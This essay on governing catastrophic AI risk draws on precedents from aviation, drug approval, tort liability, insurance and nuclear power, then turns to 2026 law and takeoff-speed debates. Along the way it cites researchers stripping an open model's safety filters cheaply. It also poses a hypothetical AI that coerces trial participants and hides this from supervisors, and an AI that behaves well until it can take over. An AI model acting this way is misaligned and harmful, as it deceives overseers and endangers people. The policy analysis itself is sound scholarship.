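On the first condition, today's AI is in some ways better placed than aviation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault causes one failure per million uses. An aircraft type that makes 2,000 flights a day would crash about once every 500 days, while a chatbot that answers a billion requests a day would fail 1,000 times daily. Its developer could find the fault within hours and, if the model runs on the company's own computers, replace every copy at once, whereas airlines needed years to refit the fuel tanks.

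The same uniformity is a danger if a fault appears only in special circumstances. Every copy of a model shares the same weights, so if those circumstances arise for all copies at once, their failures will not provide separate warnings. The 737 MAX had some of this problem, since the whole fleet shared one piece of software, but faulty sensors in two aircraft still failed more than four months apart.

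Central replacement also fails once a company has published a model's weights. A regulator can ground an aircraft and a manufacturer can recall a drug, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200.

AI products are less stable than aircraft or drugs. When regulators approve an aircraft or a drug, they can assume that customers will get the same thing. Companies replace AI models within months, and people find new ways of using a model after its developers have finished training it. Nobody discovered that GPT-3 reasoned better when told to think step by step until nine months after it became widely available to researchers. Anderljung and Korinek use this example to argue that nobody can reliably predict what such a model can do, even after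 intensive testing. A certificate would thus cover a product whose abilities were not all known. Regulators could ask for a fresh review after each important change, as aviation authorities do with modified aircraft, but somebody would have to recognize that a new prompt was an important change.

Measuring harm is easy for some uses of AI and hard for others. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the tests let it see part of the answer. Researchers could discover the failure because patients either had sepsis or did not, but no similar check exists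 for whether a model's aims are what its developers intended.

Narayanan and Kapoor find such failures reassuring, because hospitals, banks and regulators are slow to rely on complex AI where mistakes have serious consequences. They also cite the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes, with automated trading probably playing a part. About five weeks later, the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved *circuit breakers*, rules that pause trading in a share when its price moves too fast. The regulator acted quickly because the damage was obvious and the fix was cheap. A similar AI failure in a hospital or power grid could well prompt an equally quick response.

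The time between versions matters because investigators and rule-makers have to finish while their work still applies to products in use. An airline was still flying 747s when the fuel-tank rule arrived. An inquiry of that length into an AI model would end long after the developer had withdrawn the model, and the findings would help only if newer models shared the fault. The number of rounds of correction possible for AI depends on how sudden its progress is.

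### Where the one-try objection applies

The objection that people would get only one try at superintelligence is much stronger against the aviation model than against the drug model. The NTSB's method could work well for hospitals and driverless cars, but it requires that people survive the accident to investigate it.

In principle, drug regulators don't need a disaster to learn that a drug is dangerous, because they require evidence before it is sold. Trials also limit harm by starting with a few dozen people. An optimist can argue that a regulator could hold back every dangerous AI model in the same way, and that having only one try matters less if the regulator can delay it until the evidence is good. This is a strong reply to the claim that there is no historical method for preventing a danger that must not happen even once.

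Its weak point, though, is that drug trials are tries too. They work because a dose given to 50 people can harm only those 50, and because human bodies are similar enough for a trial of 3,000 patients to provide evidence about millions. A trial of a superintelligence would have to be harmless to everyone outside it and still reveal how the system would behave with real power. This is the problem of transfer again. A drug regulator's authority to refuse approval doesn't solve it, but does mean that people don't have to proceed while it remains unsolved.

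### The law in late 2026

As of December 2026, AI law borrows from both aviation and drug regulation but has not adopted the central feature of either. The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, access the models for evaluation and require the makers to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself when the documents are insufficient or when its scientific panel issues an alert about a systemic risk.

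The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which settled the details on 20 July, lets evaluators ask for a model's weights and source code, the computers that run it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. Evaluators can also make the company switch off any logging of their work, so that it doesn't learn which tests they use. Independent experts may carry out the evaluations, and the Commission must consider whether they had contracts with the company in the previous 12 months. These powers are stronger than those the FAA chose to use on the 737 MAX.

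The Commission can even keep a model off the market in an emergency. It needs only a *prima facie* finding (evidence that looks sufficient at first sight) that a company has broken the Act, together with an urgent risk of serious damage. But companies can normally release a general-purpose model without approval, and the Commission has to find any breach afterwards. The EU rules also do not create an accident investigator like the NTSB. Stanciuc, writing about the investigations into the summer's agent incidents, reports that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. It was still trying to establish this months later.

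The US government relies on AI developers to cooperate voluntarily. President Trump planned to sign an order on AI models on 21 May but pulled back because he feared it would harm American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He signed a similar one, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It tells security agencies to design a classified test of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release.

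The order therefore lets officials examine some models but not stop them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, with nobody outside to catch its mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, assess the models first. Outsiders also could not check the voluntary framework, which the White House finalised in August but had still not published on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

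Congress has considered stronger measures. The FRONTIER Act, summarized in July by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), would require developers to publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks and to report critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The largest developers would also have to use government-licensed independent verifiers. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

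States have acted on AI while Congress has not. California's SB 53, now in force, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois has worked on one. These laws resemble aviation's incident reporting more than its type certification, since none makes a company wait for state approval. The federal government has opposed some state rules. Pillsbury (2026) notes that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

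### Approval without a test

AI companies have begun to propose stricter rules for themselves, and their proposals show what an approval system would need. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law that would make the government evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the evaluators could not block a model, and that a developer could release it if the evaluators missed a deadline. This is weaker than the American drug law of 1938, under which Kelsey also had a deadline but could restart it and could refuse approval. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

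Khan's main objection is that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, or even hacking ability and help with biological weapons. OpenAI proposes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) develop these tests later, together with the companies it will evaluate. Khan thinks writing the definitions alone could take years. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and four years later officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. She also warns that Congress could cancel state laws immediately, while the federal system meant to replace them would take years to build.

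It is unclear who would build a similar regulatory system for AI. A forum post, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, describes CAISI as sidelined and short of money and talent, especially after Paul Christiano and another senior official left. The post predicts little improvement from the new office the bill would set up.

Supporters of requiring approval for AI models can cite thalidomide in response to Khan. The FDA had no reliable test for birth defects in 1960, but Richardson-Merrell still had to supply the evidence that the drug was safe. A government could likewise bar AI companies from releasing a model if nobody knows how to show that it is safe.

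When Frances Kelsey reviewed thalidomide at the FDA, she knew roughly what good evidence would look like, and other companies had produced it for other drugs. If no AI company could meet the standard, a strict rule would amount to a ban, which MIRI would welcome but most supporters of an "FDA for AI" do not intend. If officials lowered the standard until companies could meet it, approval might make people trust a model that nobody had shown to be safe, as certification did for the 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes.

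For now, officials could approve models because they are too weak to cause a catastrophe, without having to judge their aims. METR's October review found that weakness was the main reason to think Anthropic's models low-risk. Testing what a model can do is easier than testing what it would choose to do, though it can miss abilities that people discover later. An approval system on this basis could start with imperfect tests, and would become far stricter once a model was strong enough to be dangerous and its developer could not show that it was safe. The drug precedent does little to answer the political question of whether a government would then enforce the rule against a company with a very valuable product and foreign competitors close behind, because no country in 1962 stood to dominate the others by being first to sell a drug like thalidomide.

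The drug model also assumes that a product is harmless until somebody takes it. But an AI model may act while its developer is still testing it, as happened in the agent incidents of 2026. Developers can also use a model inside the company, including to build its successor, without releasing it. Approval at the point of sale would cover neither case. American drug regulation had a smaller version of this gap when Richardson-Merrell gave out tablets as an experiment, and Congress closed it by regulating the trials. The FRONTIER Act would begin to close the gap for AI by requiring large developers to report catastrophic risks from models that they use only internally. European rules, by contrast, include an exemption for research.

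## Whether markets and liability can discipline catastrophic risk

Drug companies test their products partly because of regulators, but also because a company that sold a dangerous medicine would lose customers and face lawsuits. These pressures apply even to companies that no official inspects before they sell, so they offer another reassuring precedent for AI. Some people want to rely on these pressures almost entirely. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, who would limit the government's role in AI mostly to enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. Pessimists reply that markets discourage ordinary harms but have almost no effect on the largest ones.

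### How a careless company pays

Customers can leave, injured people can sue, and insurers can raise their prices. Each of these makes safety profitable only under certain conditions.

| Pressure | How it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Buyers avoid a product with a bad record | Buyers cannot judge its safety, or the people it harms are not buyers |
| Lawsuits | Courts make the company pay for the harm | Nobody can trace the cause, or the company cannot pay |
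| Insurance | Careless companies pay higher premiums | Insurers cannot judge how careful a company is, or refuse the risk |

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an *externality*. In December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people who lived nearby. These neighbours were not the plant's customers, and the leak put the farmers who bought its pesticides in no more danger, so sales gave the owners little reason to protect the neighbours. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that markets do much more to prevent accidents that hurt a product's buyers than catastrophes that hurt outsiders.

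Lawsuits can fill part of this gap. *Tort* law lets people sue over most wrongs other than broken contracts. Even selfish drivers have a reason to drive carefully if they must pay for the injuries they cause. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants to use tort law against AI catastrophes, thinks lawsuits would work better than a tax for AI. A government can tax carbon emissions because it can measure them, but nobody can measure how much risk a particular AI model adds. Once a model has hurt someone, though, a court can often trace the harm to its maker.

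People have begun to sue AI companies over chatbots. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. They also alleged that the company had compressed months of safety testing into a week to launch a model one day before a Google release. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health. Other families have made similar claims, and a federal court in Florida let most of a case against another company, Character Technologies, go ahead.

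These cases come close to meeting all the conditions. The harm is terrible and visible, the conversations leave a written record, and the companies can afford to pay. Within weeks of the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI announced parental controls, and in November 2025 Character Technologies stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits were not the only pressure, since politicians and journalists were also pressing the companies. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, notes that empirical studies have found that the damage to a company's reputation from a lawsuit deters it more than the money it loses. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also proposes making it easier for victims to prove their case. If a model does something clearly unacceptable, such as urging a user towards suicide, a jury could infer without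 further proof that the developer had been careless.

### Industries that raced to cut corners

Competition can also push companies to neglect safety. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call a race to the bottom on safety "extremely common" in the history of industry. Their examples include American steamboats, meatpacking, mining, clothing factories and early aviation. The companies could leave others to bear the costs of poor safety, and customers could seldom judge how safe a product was. Narayanan and Kapoor find this history reassuring because the races ended once regulation made companies bear those costs.

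Steamboat passengers could see how fast a boat was but not the state of its boiler, and exploding boilers killed thousands of people in the first half of the nineteenth century. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, about 45 years after Robert Fulton began the first successful commercial steamboat service. The 1852 law required pressure tests, set up a federal inspection service and made engineers and pilots obtain licences.

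In meatpacking, the first reforms followed the interests of buyers. European governments banned American pork in the 1880s because of a parasite, and Congress responded with inspections of meat for export. In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy meat and the brutal conditions of the workers who packed it. Sinclair cared most about the workers, but the meat law Congress passed within months did little for them. This fits Trout's distinction fairly well, since readers ate the meat but did not work in the factories.

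Self-driving cars are the most recent reassuring case and the closest to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and critics often accused Tesla of using its customers to test its software. Uber sold its unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Tesla was facing lawsuits and regulators' scrutiny, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought it too early to tell how its attitude to safety would affect the company.

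Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped Waymo succeed. It probably did, although four companies are a small sample, and Waymo also had a long head start and a very rich parent company. But Cruise faced pressure from regulators as well as customers. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended the company's permit to run driverless cars. Narayanan and Kapoor call the loss of the permit a big part of why Cruise fell behind. They describe regulation's role as "small but helpful", which seems too modest, because the threat of losing a permit made an injury to one outsider so damaging to Cruise.

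Narayanan and Kapoor's own counterexample is social media. Companies competed to make their feeds more absorbing, particularly after TikTok's success, and arguably neglected safety. Markets did not correct this, and regulators were slow. Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why social media has differed from cars. Car crashes are easy to see and the car's maker is easy to identify, while researchers still disagree about whether recommendation algorithms harm people, and how much. Societies have also had more than a century to develop standards for transport, and in the car's early decades people did not think safety was the manufacturer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

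None of the successes Narayanan and Kapoor cite involved a harm too large for its industry to pay for or for society to survive. This doesn't undermine their argument, which concerns accidents with ordinary AI products. They also doubt that countries will race to cut safety standards, because most accidents hurt people in the country that permits them. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power, since people near the reactors objected. A misaligned superintelligence would not stay in the country that built it, so neighbouring countries would bear much of the risk without a say in the rules.

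### Harm larger than the company

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay what a court orders *judgment-proof*. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs others $100,000 like one that costs $30,000, because either would take everything. Shavell concluded that companies with too little to lose will take up dangerous activities they should avoid, and will be less careful than they should be in carrying them out. His example was an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

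The gap between expected harm and expected liability becomes very large at the scale that worries AI pessimists. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion wants to release an AI system with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so it expects to pay at most $1 billion. If a $2 billion safety measure would eliminate the risk, then on average buying it would leave the company worse off, although society would gain $98 billion.

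In Shavell's model, a company spends *x* on care, the chance of an accident *p*(*x*) falls as *x* rises, and an accident causes a loss *L*. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*L* is as small as possible. A company whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* will instead minimise roughly *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. To continue the example, suppose that spending *x* billion dollars divides the 1-in-1,000 chance by 1 + *x*. If the law makes companies pay for any harm they cause, they will choose as follows.

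| Company's assets | What it spends on safety | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion |
| $4 trillion | $1 billion | 1 in 2,000 | $50 billion |
| $25 trillion | $4 billion | 1 in 5,000 | $20 billion |
| $100 trillion, enough to pay in full | $9 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion |

The last company's choice is best for society. The first company spends nothing, even though it is fully liable and one of the most valuable companies in the world.

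A negligence rule can help somewhat. Under *strict liability* a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under *negligence* it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell showed that negligence gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, because it can avoid liability by taking enough care. Ramakrishnan applies this to an AI developer that has less than $1 trillion and can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, which would cost $1 trillion with one release and $5 trillion with the other. Strict liability gives the developer no financial reason to choose the safer release, since either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury to find the developer not liable.

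A company's assets also limit that incentive. If a court in the earlier example required the full $9 billion of care, the company worth $1 trillion would still rather spend nothing and accept an expected loss of $1 billion. Only a company with more than about $25 trillion would find it cheaper to comply, and no company is worth nearly that much.

*Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* recounts how large companies facing mass lawsuits over much smaller harms have also often gone bankrupt, leaving victims with "pennies on the dollar". Ramakrishnan adds that a company waiting for a ruinous verdict may take bigger risks, because it has little left to lose and only a very large profit could save it. For an AI developer, that could mean racing faster towards superintelligence.

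Company leaders care about more than the company's money. They would die in an extinction too, and most would be horrified to kill anyone. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil accepts this but says that destroying the world is still much less bad for a company's owners than for everyone together. Fear for their own lives might well stop leaders from taking a 50% risk of extinction, but it would restrain them much less at 1 in 1,000, since people accept risks of that size to themselves for money or excitement.

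Trout doubts that limited assets are the main problem for AI companies. Using 2025 figures, he finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a $20 billion liability, roughly what insurers could feasibly cover, while several start-ups probably could not. He also doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He expects the race for a market that they believe will be immense to matter more. This is plausible for a $20 billion accident, but a catastrophe costing trillions would bankrupt even the largest companies, so Trout's finding doesn't remove Shavell's problem at the scale the pessimists have in mind.

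### Insurance and the nuclear bargain

If a company can't pay for a disaster, the law could make it buy insurance from somebody who can. The premium would reflect the whole expected harm, so the company would start only projects worth the risk. In the example, the premium would be at least $100 billion, so the company would release its system only if it expected to earn more than that.

Whether insurance would also make an AI developer more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer can easily check whether a building has sprinklers and charge less if it does. Shavell imagined a utility worth $200 million that had to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer could not tell how well the utility trained its staff, the utility might train them less than it would have with its own money at stake. Shavell (2005) reached the same conclusion about compulsory insurance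 in general in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. An AI insurer could check whether a developer guarded its computers, but it would find it much harder to judge whether a training method had produced a model with the right aims.

Insurers also limit what they will cover. Weil said in the AXRP interview that policies tended to top out at about $10 billion, enough to cover about 1,000 deaths at the value of around $10 million that American regulators place on a life. He thinks the limit could go higher, and used $1 trillion in his original proposal. Insurers have lately been moving towards less cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries and losses arising from generative AI. Such exclusions can give a company more reason to prevent losses, since it has to bear them itself,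 but only up to the value of its assets.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, thinks the right insurance market will not appear by itself. He proposes that the government require a few leading developers to buy cover for catastrophes, preferably from a single specialised insurer that they own together. This insurer could learn more about the developers than an ordinary insurer could, and pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

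Nuclear power has had something similar since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how a plant's operator must compensate victims even if no one proves it was at fault. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Operators are not liable for costs above that, and Congress decides what happens next. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at around $200 billion.

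The shared layer gives each company a reason to worry about the others' safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators founded an institute that inspects their plants and compares their performance. An AI industry with a similar arrangement might police itself better than it does now. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) suggested that Price-Anderson might be a good model.

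Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the Price-Anderson model for AI. The model leaves the public to bear the largest losses, which he thinks can be tolerable for nuclear power because engineers know how to make reactors safe and regulators can require it. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so he wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes and have every reason to reduce it. He thinks a cap on liability makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, and compensation serves little purpose in a disaster that leaves few people to compensate.

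### Making companies pay for near misses

Weil's solution is to make companies pay for the risk of catastrophe even if none occurs. Courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation. Weil would have them do so when an AI system causes harm that its developer can afford to compensate for, and the way it happened suggests it could easily have been far worse.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it cannot find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives or pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also decides that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so the developer pays each victim a further $20 million on top of compensation for their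 injuries.

American law makes this difficult. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will be constitutional. In Weil's example the ratio is 200 to 1. He thinks state courts or legislatures could relax the requirement of malice or recklessness, and that some precedents support high ratios.

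Juries would also have to estimate a risk on which experts disagree enormously. Weil replies that any policy against AI risk depends on some estimate of it, and that a jury has an advantage over a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. He thinks juries need only get the number roughly right on average, but even that may be hard. If one jury accepts an estimate of 0.2% and another accepts 0.002%, the award falls from $2 billion to $20 million, and companies can hire excellent experts to argue for the lower figure.

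The proposal works only if near misses are likely enough. In the earlier example, the expected harm was $100 billion and the company owned $1 trillion. If a near miss were certain to come first, a court could charge the company the full $100 billion. If there were only a 10% chance of one, the court would have to take everything the company owned to provide the same incentive. If the chance were lower, the company could not pay a large enough award. Weil concedes that liability works badly if warning incidents are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to expect that. But an AI system that behaved well until it could take over would produce no such incidents.

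Companies might also respond to lawsuits by training their models not to commit the small, embarrassing deceptions that end up in court, without fixing the deeper fault that could lead to catastrophe. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agreed that this could happen. He proposes making the award largest where preventing the small harm would also have done the most to prevent the large one. For instance, a jury would punish deception of supervisors much more heavily than a mistaken dose. Judging this would require knowing how one failure relates to another, which alignment researchers are still trying to learn.

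The agent incidents of 2026 show what such a case might look like. The damage was small enough to pay for, and a jury would have to decide how much worse the same failure could have been with a stronger model.

Ramakrishnan's main criticism is that liability gives companies a reason not to look for danger. A developer that studies a risk and writes down what it finds creates evidence for people who may later sue it, and proof that it knew about the risk exposes it to punitive damages. Chemical makers face the same problem, but he thinks it is worse for AI because governments and outside scientists rely so heavily on developers to discover the risks. He also describes a developer choosing whether to publish a model's weights. Fear of lawsuits could favour publishing them, the riskier option, because victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to prove which model the criminals used if anyone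 could download it than if every user had gone through the company's own service.

He suggests extra damages against companies that fail to investigate, and personal liability for directors who do not hire independent auditors. But he doubts that any change in liability would be enough, and wants regulators who can check a developer's safety work before harm occurs. Weil worries that regulators know less than the companies and would write rules that were too strict in some places and too lax in others. But he wants the law to require more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that could not find an insurer and lacked the capital to insure itself could not release its model. This is close to requiring approval before release, except that an insurer would take the regulator's role.

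Others would reduce liability. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. That might encourage investigation, as Ramakrishnan wants, but the certifiers would have to pressure developers in place of the courts.

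### Anthropic's change of commitments

A company could also choose to be careful. Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It hoped rivals would copy it and start what it called a race to the top.

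Anthropic (2026) reported that its policy partly worked. The policy led the company to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require something like them.

On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with one that drops the unilateral promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which the overall danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the latter unilaterally.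 Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time such commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also promised to follow some of the stricter measures when it is confident that its rivals are doing so, and to publish regular risk reports.

Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If one developer stops, the chance falls to 7.8%. That developer gives up its whole business, while everyone benefits, including the four competitors that take its customers.

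Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument, and any competitor could use the same words to excuse going faster. Anthropic also gave other reasons, including that its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and that governments had been slow to act. It said the situation it feared, in which it would pause and others would not, had not yet arisen. The episode therefore shows that a promise which had been easy to keep became unattractive to the company as the sacrifice it might require grew, not that competition forced a company to release something dangerous.

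Anthropic kept the safeguards it could afford and that customers and governments could see, and dropped the promise whose benefits would have gone mostly to outsiders. In 2025, Trout predicted much the same for the whole industry. He argued that AI companies do plenty of research that makes their products more reliable but neglect the longer-term research that might prevent catastrophes, because its results help rivals as much as the company that funds it.

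### An argument older than AI

The claim that markets will not prevent the worst losses hardly depends on AI being new. Shavell made it forty years ago about a nuclear plant, and it applies to any company that could do far more damage than it could pay for. Congress had accepted the same point in 1957. Optimists cannot rebut it by citing cars or food, because those industries mostly caused harms that courts could trace and companies could afford, and they still needed regulation.

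Underinvestment in safety doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is, since companies could spend too little on preventing a risk that is tiny to begin with. Winter and Bullock note that people who trust the market with AI are usually sceptical, at least tacitly, about how powerful AI will become. Hardly anyone would let private buyers own nuclear weapons and rely on competition to keep them safe. So the disagreement is about how much harm AI could do, which economics cannot settle.

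AI's novelty matters more for what could replace market discipline. When Congress limited the liability of nuclear operators, it could also rely on engineers who understood how reactors failed and inspectors who could check their work. If Weil is right that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, a government that recognized the market's weakness would still not know what to require, short of banning such systems.

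## Whether the dismissals depend on sudden progress

A government that does not yet know what to require of AI companies may still have time to find out, depending on how AI improves. Only part of the pessimists' case would fail if AI improved gradually, though critics often assume that all of it requires a sudden leap, in which a harmless system becomes unstoppable within days. People use "gradual" in several senses, and some of the pessimists' dismissals of reassuring precedents require only that progress not be gradual in one of those senses.

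### Continuity, speed and difference in kind

*Continuous progress* is capability growth without a sudden large jump over the previous best system. It can still be fast, just as a sports car passes through every speed between 0 and 100 kilometres an hour but may do so in three seconds.

*Speed* is how much AI's abilities grow in a given time. It matters for safety mainly relative to how long people take to respond. If abilities double every year, that is slow for a laboratory that can retrain a model in two months but fast for a parliament that needs three years to pass a law.

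A *difference in kind* is a change that stops lessons about weaker systems from applying to stronger ones, and it can happen without any jump in ability. If a cook heats a pan of water by one degree a minute, the temperature rises smoothly, but at 100 degrees the water boils, and little that the cook saw at 60 degrees would have suggested it. An AI system's ability could likewise grow smoothly until it could win a struggle with its makers, and its reasons for behaving well might change at that point.

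### The takeoff debates

Researchers have argued about these properties as part of a debate over *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it on a blog in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries and each invention makes others possible, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design might go from below human level to far above it in weeks or even hours.

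Hanson also thought change could be fast. In an article the same year, he noted that the world economy had doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry. He estimated that another shift on that scale would make it double every week to month. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else. If the economy doubled every month, it would double 36 times in the three years a regulator might take to write a rule, so the rule would come too late even if no company had leapt ahead of the rest.

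Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean growth averaging about 19% a year over those four years, roughly six times today's rate.

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already useful enough to transform the economy. People who expect a sudden leap often point to human evolution, because humans took over the planet with brains not very different from those of chimpanzees. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for skill at science and technology, so a small change could bring an enormous gain. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful at every stage,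 so they are less likely to leave such a gain undiscovered until late.

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in late 2021. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of part of the exchange, calls Christiano's side *gradualists* and Yudkowsky's side *catastrophists*, who expect something like a phase transition around human-level AGI. They had trouble finding events on which their forecasts clearly differed. One they found was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

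Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky's view by a modest factor of about two, and it is mostly evidence about speed. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, which earned a silver medal and was one point short of gold. AI improved at olympiad mathematics faster than the gradualist expected, but it still passed through an intermediate step.

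### How often technology has jumped

AI Impacts, Grace's research group, tried to count past jumps. For each of 38 measures of progress, such as the height of the tallest building or the time needed to cross the Atlantic, it extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years ahead of that trend each new record came. *Discontinuous progress investigation* lists 20 trends with a jump worth at least ten years of earlier progress. In 15 of those, a jump was worth at least 100 years.

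Many of the apparent jumps were doubtful because the earlier data were patchy. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) counted only ten that were both worth a century of progress and clearly out of line with the past. About a third of the trends contained at least one. In any given year a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump, or 2% over twenty years, yet these jumps supplied about 14% of all the progress.

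Grace treats the one-third figure as an upper bound for technology in general, because the researchers often looked at a technology after somebody had suggested that it had jumped. *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates that about 4 of 50 technologies would pass the same test, and says that even this is probably too many. The two AI trends in Grace's collection were smooth. Chess programs improved steadily except for one result in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend, and AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend at labelling images.

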